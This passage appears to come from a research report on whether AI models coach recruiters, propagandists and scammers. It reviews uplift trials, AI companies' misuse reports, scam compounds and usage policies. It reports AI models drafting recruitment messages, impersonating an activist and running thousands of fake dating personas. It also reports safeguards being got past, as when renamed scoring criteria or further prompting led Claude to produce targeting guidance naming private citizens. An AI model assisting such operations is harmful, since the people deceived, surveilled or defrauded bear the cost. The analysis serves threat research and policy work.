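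*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a smaller trial, with ten participants, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five people with ChatGPT and the internet completed a standard procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the other group had succeeded. If the same four people would have succeeded on their first attempt with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

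The Los Alamos researchers tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later text version avoided this mistake, but some users said its long answers slowed them down. Someone trying to persuade people on their doorsteps, with advice coming through an earpiece, would have even less time to sort through a long answer.

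AI coaching should work better for conversation than for laboratory work, because a chatbot can play a suspicious voter but can't reproduce the feel of an instrument. A voice model can also interrupt or sound annoyed. The laboratory results are more relevant to the physical side of face-to-face work, such as where to stand or how to read a face. A novice might learn more about those skills from a video or an experienced canvasser.

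### Larger gains on a screen

AI helped novices far more when the biology tasks required only answers or code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The 4.16-fold improvement that the researchers report is a ratio of odds.

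The novices using AI may have contributed little to this improvement. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge, and the novices' answers often appeared to contain text written by a model. The result is therefore more like automating the task than coaching the novices to do it.

AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a scientific paper containing the key method. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI 53%. The researchers think participants got much of the help from the paper that they would otherwise have got from AI. The comparison is unreliable, because some of the AI group's models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, the result fits the idea that AI adds less where an organisation already has good written procedures.

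Participants in the AI groups could consult the models throughout these biology trials. The results therefore measure how well participants performed with AI help, and can't show what they would have remembered or been able to do alone a month later.

The trials also used models from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones now exist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could enable. Newer models are likely to give novices more accurate help, especially with choices that depend on knowledge. But accuracy alone may not make them better at teaching. Bastani and colleagues' students did worse after using a GPT-4 chatbot that was wrong half the time, and Liu and colleagues' participants also did worse after using GPT-5 supplied with the correct answers.

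## Recruiters and propagandists in AI companies' misuse reports

AI companies publish reports on some of the users they ban, and these reports show how recruiters and propagandists use models in real operations. None of five such reports from 2026, one by Anthropic and four by OpenAI, describes anyone who rehearsed with a model and then acted without it. In the closest cases, models translated and gave advice during conversations, wrote speeches for other people to deliver, and drafted manuals for staff.

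Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed of the five reports. It gives each group of offenders a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The table sorts the most relevant cases by what Claude supplied.

| Case | What Claude supplied | Intended users | What they keep after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment in Syria (GTG-14010) | Live assistance and drafted messages | An operator who spoke no Arabic | Perhaps some skill at choosing and approaching people |
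| UN testimony (GTG-84002) | Scripts | Two speakers | The finished speeches |
| Radio operation in Bangui (GTG-04001) | Scripts, talking points and criteria for scoring staff | Journalists, managers and spokespeople | The texts and the criteria |
| Iranian propaganda institutions (GTG-34001) | Manuals on running influence operations | The institutions' staff | Manuals, at least partly usable without AI |
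| Chinese security bureau (GTG-14021) | A manual on using AI | The bureau's staff | A manual that is useful only with another model |

### How a company finds and selects its cases

An investigation usually starts when the company's own systems flag an account or an outsider sends a tip. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, led Anthropic to the Bangui operation, and one from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan operation. Investigators look for linked accounts and search the public internet for matching text and names. The company then bans the accounts, shares what it learned with other firms or the authorities, and publishes some of the cases.

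A social media company usually notices propaganda once people are posting it, whereas an AI company may notice it while someone is still planning or writing it. But Anthropic writes, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live," and it then relies on public sources and other companies' data. OpenAI has the same problem. For the scams in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), the main evidence of harm was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

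The published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Careless offenders are probably overrepresented too, because they are easier to identify. The Iranian operators in GTG-34001, for example, hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

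The reports are strongest on what users asked for and how the model responded, because the company has the conversations. They are weaker on who the users were, and Anthropic says how confident it is in some of its attributions. They are weakest on what happened to the people those users targeted, and they can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

Anthropic's claims about uplift need similar caution. In its section on cyberattacks, it defines uplift as how much more harm offenders caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Investigators have no comparison group of similar offenders without AI, so its claims are informed judgements rather than measurements like those in the trials.

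### An operator with no Arabic

In the Syrian case, an operator who worked in Chinese tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-west China, and some had recently joined Syria's new army in units that China designates as terrorist. The operator looked for people in Syria who might have access to those units and offered them money for information. Anthropic considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government and assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security.

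The operator first used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used these to profile candidates, noting signs of financial stress, separation from family or disillusionment, and scored them by how approachable they seemed. It then helped plan an approach lasting several days and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic. When people replied, Claude translated their answers and advised the operator during the conversation. The operator also told Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for dialect, military terms and their likely effect on the reader.

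Most of what Anthropic calls "live AI-coached recruitment" was live assistance rather than coaching. The operator couldn't have learned Arabic in a few days, so without Claude or another translator they couldn't have read the next reply.

The expert's checks were closer to coaching because they came before a message went out. But Claude had drafted much of the text it was checking, so the operator may have been giving the model its own answers to correct. An operator who couldn't read the Arabic drafts couldn't learn from them as examples, only from any explanations that came with them.

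Some skills, such as deciding whom to approach and how quickly to make an offer, would have carried over even if the operator didn't learn the language. The operator could use them in Chinese or teach them to a colleague who spoke Arabic. The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seemed to learn from live suggestions, but they had months to do so and could read the text. A few days of translated chat is a much less promising way to learn.

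The logs might contain better evidence of learning, such as the operator anticipating more of the expert's objections in later instructions, although this wouldn't show what the operator could do alone. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison of earlier and later instructions, or say whether anyone in Syria agreed to become an informant.

Claude declined several of the operator's requests, including ones for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. The operator therefore did not get some of the most harmful help, but Claude still assisted with the recruitment from the choice of targets to the final write-up.

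In another operation, GTG-84006, Claude replaced the human recruiter for much of the conversation. People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts from a copy of his account. Anthropic believes the contacts didn't know AI was involved. Impersonating the activist let the operation use his contacts' existing trust in him, which coaching a recruiter can't easily provide.

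OpenAI's nearest equivalent is an operation it calls "Silver Lining Playbook". Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft emails from a fake consultancy, offering paid work to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails invited recipients to a video call. A recruiter might have rehearsed for the call with ChatGPT, since recipients could ask unexpected questions, but OpenAI doesn't describe any rehearsal. One user asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video, which would change the recruiter's appearance but wouldn't improve the conversation. OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the emails or replied to them.

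### Words for other people to deliver

A person can deliver a speech written by a model without learning how to write or argue, and the provider can't observe the delivery. In GTG-84002, a single user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic links the campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user had Claude write testimony for two named people to give at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that ensured neither speech mentioned the Emirates. The user had also assumed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, so that material serving one side in Sudan's war would seem to come from independent local witnesses.

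Anthropic's accounts of whether the testimony was delivered differ. Its overview of influence operations lists "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In the case itself, Anthropic says only that the user wrote the testimony for two people to deliver, and that it can't confirm the testimony reached its intended audience. Both accounts could be true if the speakers read out their texts but Anthropic doesn't know whether the right delegates paid attention. Without further detail, the case is firm evidence that Claude wrote the speeches but weaker evidence that anyone gave them.

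Even if the speeches went ahead, the speakers needed only to read them aloud. Rehearsing answers to hostile questions would have been coaching, but Anthropic doesn't mention any rehearsal. It also doesn't say whether the speakers knew who had written the speeches.

The Bangui case, GTG-04001, involved less rigid preparation. A Russian-speaking user in the capital of the Central African Republic ran a daily propaganda operation through a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The user supplied the topics and the pro-Russian line, and Claude wrote the scripts, posts and briefings. Claude also drafted talking points for spokespeople at the Russian House, a cultural centre that Russia uses for political influence. A spokesperson with talking points still has to choose among them and phrase them during an interview, and may remember the arguments afterwards.

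The user also managed staff with Claude's help. Claude wrote job descriptions, employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, criteria for scoring articles, and a three-strike dismissal process. The user then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude whom to keep. When Claude flagged the political weighting of the scores, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

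Scoring could train journalists if they received the scores with explanations and then revised their work. But Anthropic describes the scoring as mainly a way to decide whom to dismiss. Hackenburg and colleagues' tournament suggests that selecting journalists may have been a better use of resources than training them.

The operation also had access to human training. It traded airtime on the station for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state media programme that trains foreign journalists, so coaching from an AI might have added little.

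In this case, Claude most firmly refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Unlike most of the influence operations in Anthropic's report, this one already had an audience, because the station broadcast its material daily on FM radio.

### Manuals for staff

One user can write a manual with a model's help, and many colleagues can then learn from it without ever opening an account. GTG-34001 covers three accounts, each tied to an Iranian state propaganda institution. Their users had Anthropic's model help write guidebooks on doctrine and on running influence operations, including systems of fake personas and schedules for spreading posts. One of the institutions, in Mashhad, ran a "content factory" that used dozens of activists across several provinces.

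If those activists studied the guidebooks, the provider would have no logs of their training, as with the shared examples in the invented fraud firm, and banning the guidebooks' author wouldn't remove existing copies.

However, Anthropic doesn't report that the activists used the guidebooks or became better propagandists. The institutions also had their own ideology, staff and distribution channels. Anthropic claims that Claude produced plans and other material that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. Saving that work could matter a great deal to the institutions without teaching anyone a new skill.

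In GTG-14021, a local state security bureau in China used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad, then had it help write a manual on the method for the rest of the bureau. The manual included a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. It covered surveillance rather than propaganda, but a propaganda office could train its staff in the same way.

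Staff who learn from such a manual get better at using AI but still depend on it. A ban would stop them only until they found another model, which may not take long. In February, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that teams in one province had experimented with open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. The Iranian guidebooks seem less dependent on a model, since people can follow a posting schedule or play a persona without one.

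Safeguards worked inconsistently in the Chinese cases that Anthropic groups with the bureau. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

Anthropic's overview also mentions that one actor was "building a course to teach the workflow to others". This is the report's most direct reference to training, but it is a single sentence, with no case number or details about who took the course or whether the actor finished it. The sentence appears in a passage about operations that keep their doctrine and instructions in files for a model to reuse, so the students would probably have learned to run AI systems. The teacher may have been the human who designed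 the course.

### People and training in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's 2026 reports contain similar fragmentary evidence of operators using ChatGPT to manage staff. In an operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate working instructions, apparently to brief a colleague in Pakistan. The user in Pakistan separately asked the model to help carry out another set of instructions. According to OpenAI, the instructions included how often to post and how to make fake accounts convincing.

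In another operation, which published articles about African politics, the teacher may have been a human manager. The ChatGPT user sometimes pasted in Russian instructions attributed to this manager, including edits and detailed feedback on articles. The user could have learned from that feedback by revising the articles personally, but would have learned much less by passing it straight to the model. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the revision the user did.

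Some operations also planned in-person work. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events. OpenAI found no in-person activity that matched the proposal and describes no attempt to train the agents.

Organisations can also get people to represent them without teaching them to deceive. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that employed people in Latin America, who did their research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for a Russian operation. An employee who believes the cover story doesn't have to lie and may sound more sincere than a coached propagandist.

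OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that may also have had real representatives. Online traces suggest that a few people in Israel submitted articles or attended conferences on its behalf, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian operators. The company's two other reports from the summer, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), describe AI being used for content, translation and office work, but again no rehearsal.

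The clearest example of an operation that continued without the model dates from October 2025, when the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT, though the operators may have used other models. The case shows that an established organisation can do without a particular model. It doesn't show that a model had trained the organisation's staff, because they had not learned the plan from ChatGPT.

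### Why rehearsal might be missing from the reports

Some offenders use models as critics. In a weapons case, GTG-17001, a user in China had Claude play a hostile expert and attack successive drafts of a proposal for an anti-torpedo system. The user then used the criticism to improve the next draft. Anthropic says this shortened the usual cycle of human review. A recruiter could prepare for a difficult meeting in the same way, although the user in the published case was improving a document rather than practicing for a conversation.

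Rehearsal may be rare among recruiters and propagandists because automation and ready-made text are more useful to them. Much of the activity in these reports was posts, articles and messages, which a model can write itself. An operation that needed people could hire experienced staff or deceive ordinary employees about the operation's purpose.

But companies are also less likely to detect rehearsal, which is often dual-use and produces no posts for investigators to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where requests such as translating text or creating a website could be innocent or abusive depending on their context.

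Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 influence operations rely mainly on coaching, and that a provider detects 1% of those and 10% of the rest. It would detect about 90 of the other operations and one that relies on coaching. Anthropic's report includes nine influence operations. If the provider also published nine, chosen at random from its 91 cases, the chance of including the coaching case would be 9/91, or about 10%.

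Even if the provider detected both kinds equally well, a report could easily miss coaching. With ten coaching operations among 100 detected cases, the chance that nine random choices include none of them is

(90 × 89 × … × 82) / (100 × 99 × … × 92) ≈ 37%

Companies don't choose which cases to publish at random. Anthropic looks for novel cases, so it would have reason to publish a clear example of a propagandist who had trained with Claude. The absence of such an example from its reports is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than the calculation suggests, provided Anthropic could recognise one. Google and Microsoft also publish threat research, which could contain examples that the five reports lack.

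To recognise such a case, a provider would need evidence from both before and after the person acted. OpenAI could confirm part of the Takaichi campaign because the user's status report included a hashtag, which investigators then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. If a recruiter practised with a model and then met someone in a café, the provider could connect the practice to the meeting only if the recruiter later told the model about it or an outside investigator supplied the link.

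## Scam workers and fraudulent job applicants

Reports on fraud describe people who rehearsed with a model, unlike the published cases of recruiters and propagandists. North Koreans who apply for remote jobs under false names have used Claude for mock interviews and, once hired, have kept asking it for help with the job. Workers in South-East Asia's scam compounds also use AI mostly for live help, usually after weeks of ordinary training. In a dating-app fraud in 2026, the AI held conversations by itself, and people were hired to do what it couldn't.

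### New tools for old scams

Most of the scammers that OpenAI banned in 2025 had added AI to their existing methods. They used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, also used it for office administration, including assigning desks and dormitory places. Some of the operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

In one Cambodian scheme, people who joined a WhatsApp group found half a dozen members already discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had invented the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so a newcomer could follow it for some time before anyone had to answer an unscripted question.

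In OpenAI's account, the case closest to teaching was an investment scam probably run from Nigeria. Its operators asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America, which they could have reused without the model. But they also asked it to check their proposed adverts against a platform's rules, and they would have needed that help again for the next advert.

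In July 2026, OpenAI described a Cambodian network whose members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Some posed first as a romantic partner and later as an investment adviser. OpenAI describes no use of ChatGPT to teach new workers these roles, though they would have had to learn several quite different ones. Members used the model to produce personas, translations and forged documents. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and its members mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

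The network also used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs in the border city of Poipet, with flights, meals and work permits included. Other users recorded workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. This suggests that the network still needed people to do the chatting and was holding some of them by force.

### Forced work in KK Park

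Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, described this kind of work to Reuters (*ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, Insurance Journal, 2025). A recruitment agency had promised him a customer service job in Thailand. He says kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, a heavily guarded compound in Myanmar, where he spent four months.

Okindo targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their adverts on property websites. He posed as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. He had to keep at least ten conversations going and persuade two agents a day to deposit money. The bosses beat workers who missed their quotas and shocked them with electric batons.

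The bosses also supplied a script for each day of a week-long scam. When an agent asked about something the script didn't cover, such as cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular town, Okindo copied the question into ChatGPT and used its answer. He also used ChatGPT to sound American and to improvise new approaches. He says some of these worked even on people who had already lost money to fraud.

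Most of this was live assistance. The new approaches are harder to classify, because Okindo could have remembered a successful idea and reused it, much as the customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seem to have learned from suggested replies. But nobody tested what he could do without the chatbot, so we can't tell from his account how much he learned.

Reuters couldn't verify all the details of Okindo's story. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from scam compounds. His story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers. One of them, a Burmese man in a different compound, said ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once with generated poems and flirtatious messages.

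A captive may not want to use the skill after leaving. Okindo got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity to KK Park and other compounds, and went home to Kenya. His captors lost whatever skill he had acquired. Captors who keep losing workers this way have good reason to prefer tools that make a novice useful immediately.

### Training first, ChatGPT afterwards

Many scam workers are trafficking victims. Of the 145 insiders in the study by Gressel and colleagues, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily.

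Workers had weeks of training before they started using ChatGPT. They then followed a standard routine of copying text into it and pasting its output into their chat with the victim. ChatGPT improved the tone of their drafts, translated messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and wrote replies based on what the victim had said.

Some managers have started giving staff collections of ChatGPT prompts that have worked well, though at most 11 of the 34 insiders reported this. The collections spread know-how, but like the Chinese security bureau's manual, they mainly teach staff to use a model.

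Scam compounds may have little need to train workers with AI, since pasting in a reply takes less skill than writing one. If workers copy the replies without studying them, as many students did in the maths trials, a compound could use AI heavily for years and still produce few people who can do the work without it.

### Mock interviews for North Korean IT workers

North Korea earns money despite international sanctions by placing workers in remote IT jobs under false identities. Facilitators in other countries provide identity documents, receive the laptops that employers send, and sometimes take part in interviews. According to US authorities, a facilitator in Arizona kept such laptops running for workers abroad, and this "laptop farm" helped place more than 300 people.

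Okta, a company that makes login software, tracked the AI services that these facilitators used. Some offered mock interviews, in which an AI agent questions an applicant by text or webcam, criticises the performance and suggests improvements. Applicants also signed in to services that teach programming languages, which Okta thinks gave them a "cursory awareness" of the skills an employer wanted.

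Both uses fit the definition of coaching, but Okta couldn't observe anything after the login page, so it inferred what people did from what each service offered. It also suspects that facilitators used mock interviews to check whether a digitally altered face would fool an interviewer, which would test the software rather than train the applicant.

Anthropic had the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) divides the North Korean workers' use of Claude as follows.

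| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building web pages and interfaces | 61% |
| General programming | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Programming for servers | 3% |

Interview preparation included mock interviews, coaching and drafting answers. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of all the activity was consistent with someone already having a job.

It is unclear how much the rehearsals helped applicants get those jobs, because they also had live assistance. Anthropic mentions real-time help with coding tests. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes similar applicants, probably linked to North Korea, who used ChatGPT to answer questions during interviews. An applicant could pass that way without having learned anything from a mock interview.

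If the rehearsals did help, applicants only had to remember the prepared answers until the interview was over. Okta believes that a large-scale scheme can be profitable even if each job lasts only a few weeks or months. It also tells employers to watch for staff who perform much worse than they did at interview, which is what employers would see if interview practice hadn't prepared them for the job.

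### Could they work without Claude?

Anthropic concludes that the workers depended completely on AI. They didn't appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet public reporting suggested that they were passing technical interviews and keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

The 80% figure is poor evidence for this conclusion. Suppose a worker prepares for two weeks, then keeps a job for sixteen, and uses Claude equally often throughout. Preparation would make up 2/18, or 11%, of the worker's use, even if it had worked perfectly. Many competent programmers also use AI all day.

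Anthropic's simulated examples of the workers' prompts include basic questions about using Outlook and about a colleague's remark on the first picnic of the season. These questions suggest real gaps in office skills and English. But the logs probably make the workers look less capable than they were, because people ask a model about what they don't know, and the logs leave out any work they did without it.

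A fairer test would compare the same worker's requests over several months, or measure their work when Claude was unavailable. Anthropic's bans made the second test possible. If the workers couldn't do their jobs without AI, their employers should have noticed a sudden decline in their work, unless the workers switched to another model. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the workers after the bans.

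Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a milder form of dependence. Microsoft found that a North Korean group it calls Jasper Sleet used AI to reduce language barriers, reply faster and meet employers' daily expectations. It says AI can help such workers answer technical questions and produce code "even in unfamiliar domains", which implies they are familiar with some others. Microsoft didn't test the workers without AI either, and it gives no sign that they needed less help as they gained experience.

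The North Korean case is therefore better evidence that AI can replace training than that it can provide it. According to Anthropic, the regime used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. With Claude, it could also use people who lacked that education. However, these workers left far more traces than workers with the old training would have. OpenAI points out that using AI at every step exposed the operators, because its investigators could observe each stage and warn other companies.

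### Thousands of AI personas

In GTG-15001, a dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered, an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run the fake profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. The AI's messages went to users without anyone copying and pasting them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

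Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 169,000 a day. A person sending one message a minute for ten hours a day would send 600. If the personas sent all the messages in Anthropic's count, they sent as many as about 280 such people would.

The studio still recruited real people as gig workers and mixed their profiles with the fake ones, with about one real profile for every three fake ones. It paid them to message users, talk to them on live video calls and follow them back on social media. The calls and follows helped convince users that the apps were genuine. In text conversations, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

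This is live assistance that requires almost no skill, since the worker doesn't have to think of a reply or even edit one. If the one-to-three ratio held across the whole network, there would have been nearly 1,600 real profiles, so the studio may have used many people. But it had little reason to train them for the text conversations, and Anthropic mentions no training for the video calls.

The studio's business model also made the work easier to automate. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio could profit from a long, pleasant conversation without persuading anyone to make a large payment. Romance-baiting scams are harder to automate because most of the money comes at the end, when the victim may resist.

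GTG-15001 also went further than similar schemes. Anthropic compares it to a 2025 case in which someone offered other scammers a bot that wrote dating messages for them. In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency in Cambodia that used both an automated chatbot and manual use of ChatGPT to target young men in Indonesia.

### How much of a scam compound could AI replace?

Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labour is conversational work that AI could readily take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% ran the division, laundered money, maintained the technology and got victims to invest.

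That is an estimate of how many jobs are exposed to automation, and people could keep doing much of the work for some time. Suppose AI allowed each of the division's 261 chat workers to handle three times as many victims. The division could then do the same amount of business with 87 chat workers and its 39 other staff, or 126 people instead of 300. Or it could keep all its chat workers and pursue three times as many victims. It would then need more people who could do the final stage, persuading victims to hand over money, so automating the early stages could increase demand for that skill.

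Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial is the most direct evidence that AI can do the chat workers' job. Participants gave the AI partner significantly higher overall trust scores than the human one (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI sometimes forgot a name or introduced itself twice, but participants accepted its excuses. The result is consistent with AI outperforming canvassers and debaters in text conversations.

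The trial's best-known result, that 46% of participants installed an app for the AI and 18% for the human, is less secure. All 22 participants talked to both partners, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. If all four also installed the AI's app, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. The probability of a split at least that uneven, if both partners were equally persuasive, is

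2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

If nobody installed both apps, the split would be ten to four, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The human also recommended a different kind of app (a puzzle game) than the AI did (a productivity tool), so some participants may have preferred one app regardless of who recommended it.

The trial used only text, with no voice notes, calls or video. It is therefore good evidence about the work Claude did in GTG-15001, but it can't show whether AI could have replaced the people who took the video calls.

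### Faces, voices and the final payment

The cases suggest that people are still useful for tasks that involve a live appearance, a physical address or a large payment, but AI already helps with most of these tasks.

| Task | How AI helps | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Video calls with victims | Swaps the caller's face | Hold the conversation, sometimes as themselves |
| Remote job interviews | Suggests answers and disguises voices | Speak to the interviewer |
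| Identity checks | Edits photographs and forges documents | Lend real documents or stand in for the applicant |
| Receiving a work laptop | Writes adverts for helpers | Accept the delivery and keep the machine running |
| Taking a victim's savings | Produces fake trading screens and messages | Respond when the victim hesitates |

Face-swapping has become common. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues described synthetic media, such as brief "verification" calls with a swapped face. Microsoft reports that Jasper Sleet's workers used voice-changing software to disguise their accents during interviews. Microsoft has also seen offenders use altered video to hide their gender or nationality.

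When software changes how a person looks or sounds, someone still has to decide what to say. A scam compound no longer needs a worker who resembles the photographs on a fake profile, so it can assign video calls to whoever talks best. That could make speaking skills more valuable, and people could practise them with an AI that plays a suspicious victim. But a short verification call may require little more than a greeting and a plausible excuse to hang up.

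AI may eventually make the calls too. Microsoft's investigators had seen early experiments with AI agents that make decisions and carry out tasks, but not on a large scale, partly because the agents were unreliable. GTG-15001's studio used models from several companies and had strong reasons to automate. When no real person was available, it showed users pre-recorded video. But it still paid people to make live calls in April 2026, which suggests that people were more convincing or cheaper than the synthetic alternatives.

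People may keep handling the final payment for longer. According to the insiders, syndicates leave this stage to senior staff because a mistake could waste weeks of work. Automating it would also save little, since it is short and involves few workers. Senior staff would benefit most from rehearsing difficult conversations, but they also have the most real experience. The coached debaters' small gain suggests that a few hours with an AI might not improve these staff much.

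Other tasks depend more on a person's location than on their skill, and coaching can't give a worker in North Korea an American address. The scheme OpenAI described in 2025 recruited people in North America to run laptops, and some operators who posed as applicants may have been in Africa.

Only some employer checks can catch a well-rehearsed applicant. Okta suggests asking a candidate whose face looks digitally altered to hold a hand in front of it. This can expose face-altering software, but not an applicant who appears as themselves and has learned the answers. Okta also recommends verifying identity repeatedly, from the application to the first day at work, which can expose a false identity even if the applicant interviews perfectly.

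## What usage policies and safety frameworks say about coaching

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies don't mention coaching people. They indirectly prohibit it for fraud or covert propaganda, and mostly don't restrict it for lawful persuasion. The companies' pre-release tests focus on what a model will write or do, so they don't measure how well someone persuades others after practising with it.

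### OpenAI's rules for political campaigns

OpenAI prohibits political campaigning with its models but defines campaigning narrowly. Its guidance for campaigns, which was the same in June and September 2026, limits the term to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may not automate outreach, run public-facing campaign chatbots or use a model to choose which message each voter gets. They may get help with speeches, scripts and talking points "that will be delivered by a person".

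The stated reason for these limits is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. OpenAI also hopes that AI will take over office work so that campaigners can spend more time with voters. Coaching fits the second aim, since a volunteer who has practised may be willing to knock on more doors. The public would also need time to adapt if coaching made thousands of volunteers far more persuasive, but the coached debaters' small gain is little evidence that it would.

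OpenAI's examples of permitted and prohibited uses don't mention rehearsal. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging, or that automates its distribution. Practising with a tool does neither, so OpenAI probably allows it. But OpenAI prohibits public-facing chatbots that interact with "supporters", and most volunteers are supporters. A tool that only registered volunteers can open is arguably not public-facing. A practice website open to anyone is more likely to violate the policy, even if it exists to teach visitors rather than to win their votes.

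OpenAI doesn't limit how many volunteers may read out the same script or how many voters may hear it. But a campaign may not use a model to create texts or emails, or messages tailored to particular voters or groups, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The same sentence can therefore be allowed in a phone call but not in a text message. It's unclear whether OpenAI would allow separate phone scripts for pensioners and students, which are tailored to groups but delivered by a person.

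Live assistance is just as unclear. A volunteer with an earpiece speaks the words, but the model adapts them to each voter, and a campaign with hundreds of such volunteers would be adapting its messaging at scale. Coaching avoids the problem because a model can teach volunteers to recognise a worried parent and talk about schools, but the volunteers decide for themselves what to say to each voter.

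### Fraud, propaganda and lawful persuasion

OpenAI's rule on fraud depends on the user's purpose. The company's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit any use for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". This covers someone who practises a scam with a model as well as someone who has the model send the messages. It does not stop a bank from having its staff rehearse with a simulated scammer to learn the warning signs. However, the bank and the scammer may type the same request, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor identified.

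Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, covers teaching fraud more explicitly. Users may not "undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" scams or social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Teaching a scammer facilitates a scam. Anthropic also prohibits facilitating violent extremism or human trafficking, so its rules extend to coaching someone who recruits for an extremist group or lures workers to a scam compound.

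Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits generating or distributing content that facilitates illegal activities. A model's comments on a practice scam call are content, so this rule should cover coaching. On a help page, Google gives the example of using generated content in frauds or scams. That example fits coaching less well, because a coached scammer may use nothing that the model wrote.

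SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes Grok. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) starts from a broader principle, aiming to maximise users' control while keeping use "compliant with the law, responsible and safe for humanity". That standard would rule out rehearsing a fraud but would normally allow rehearsing a lawful sales pitch.

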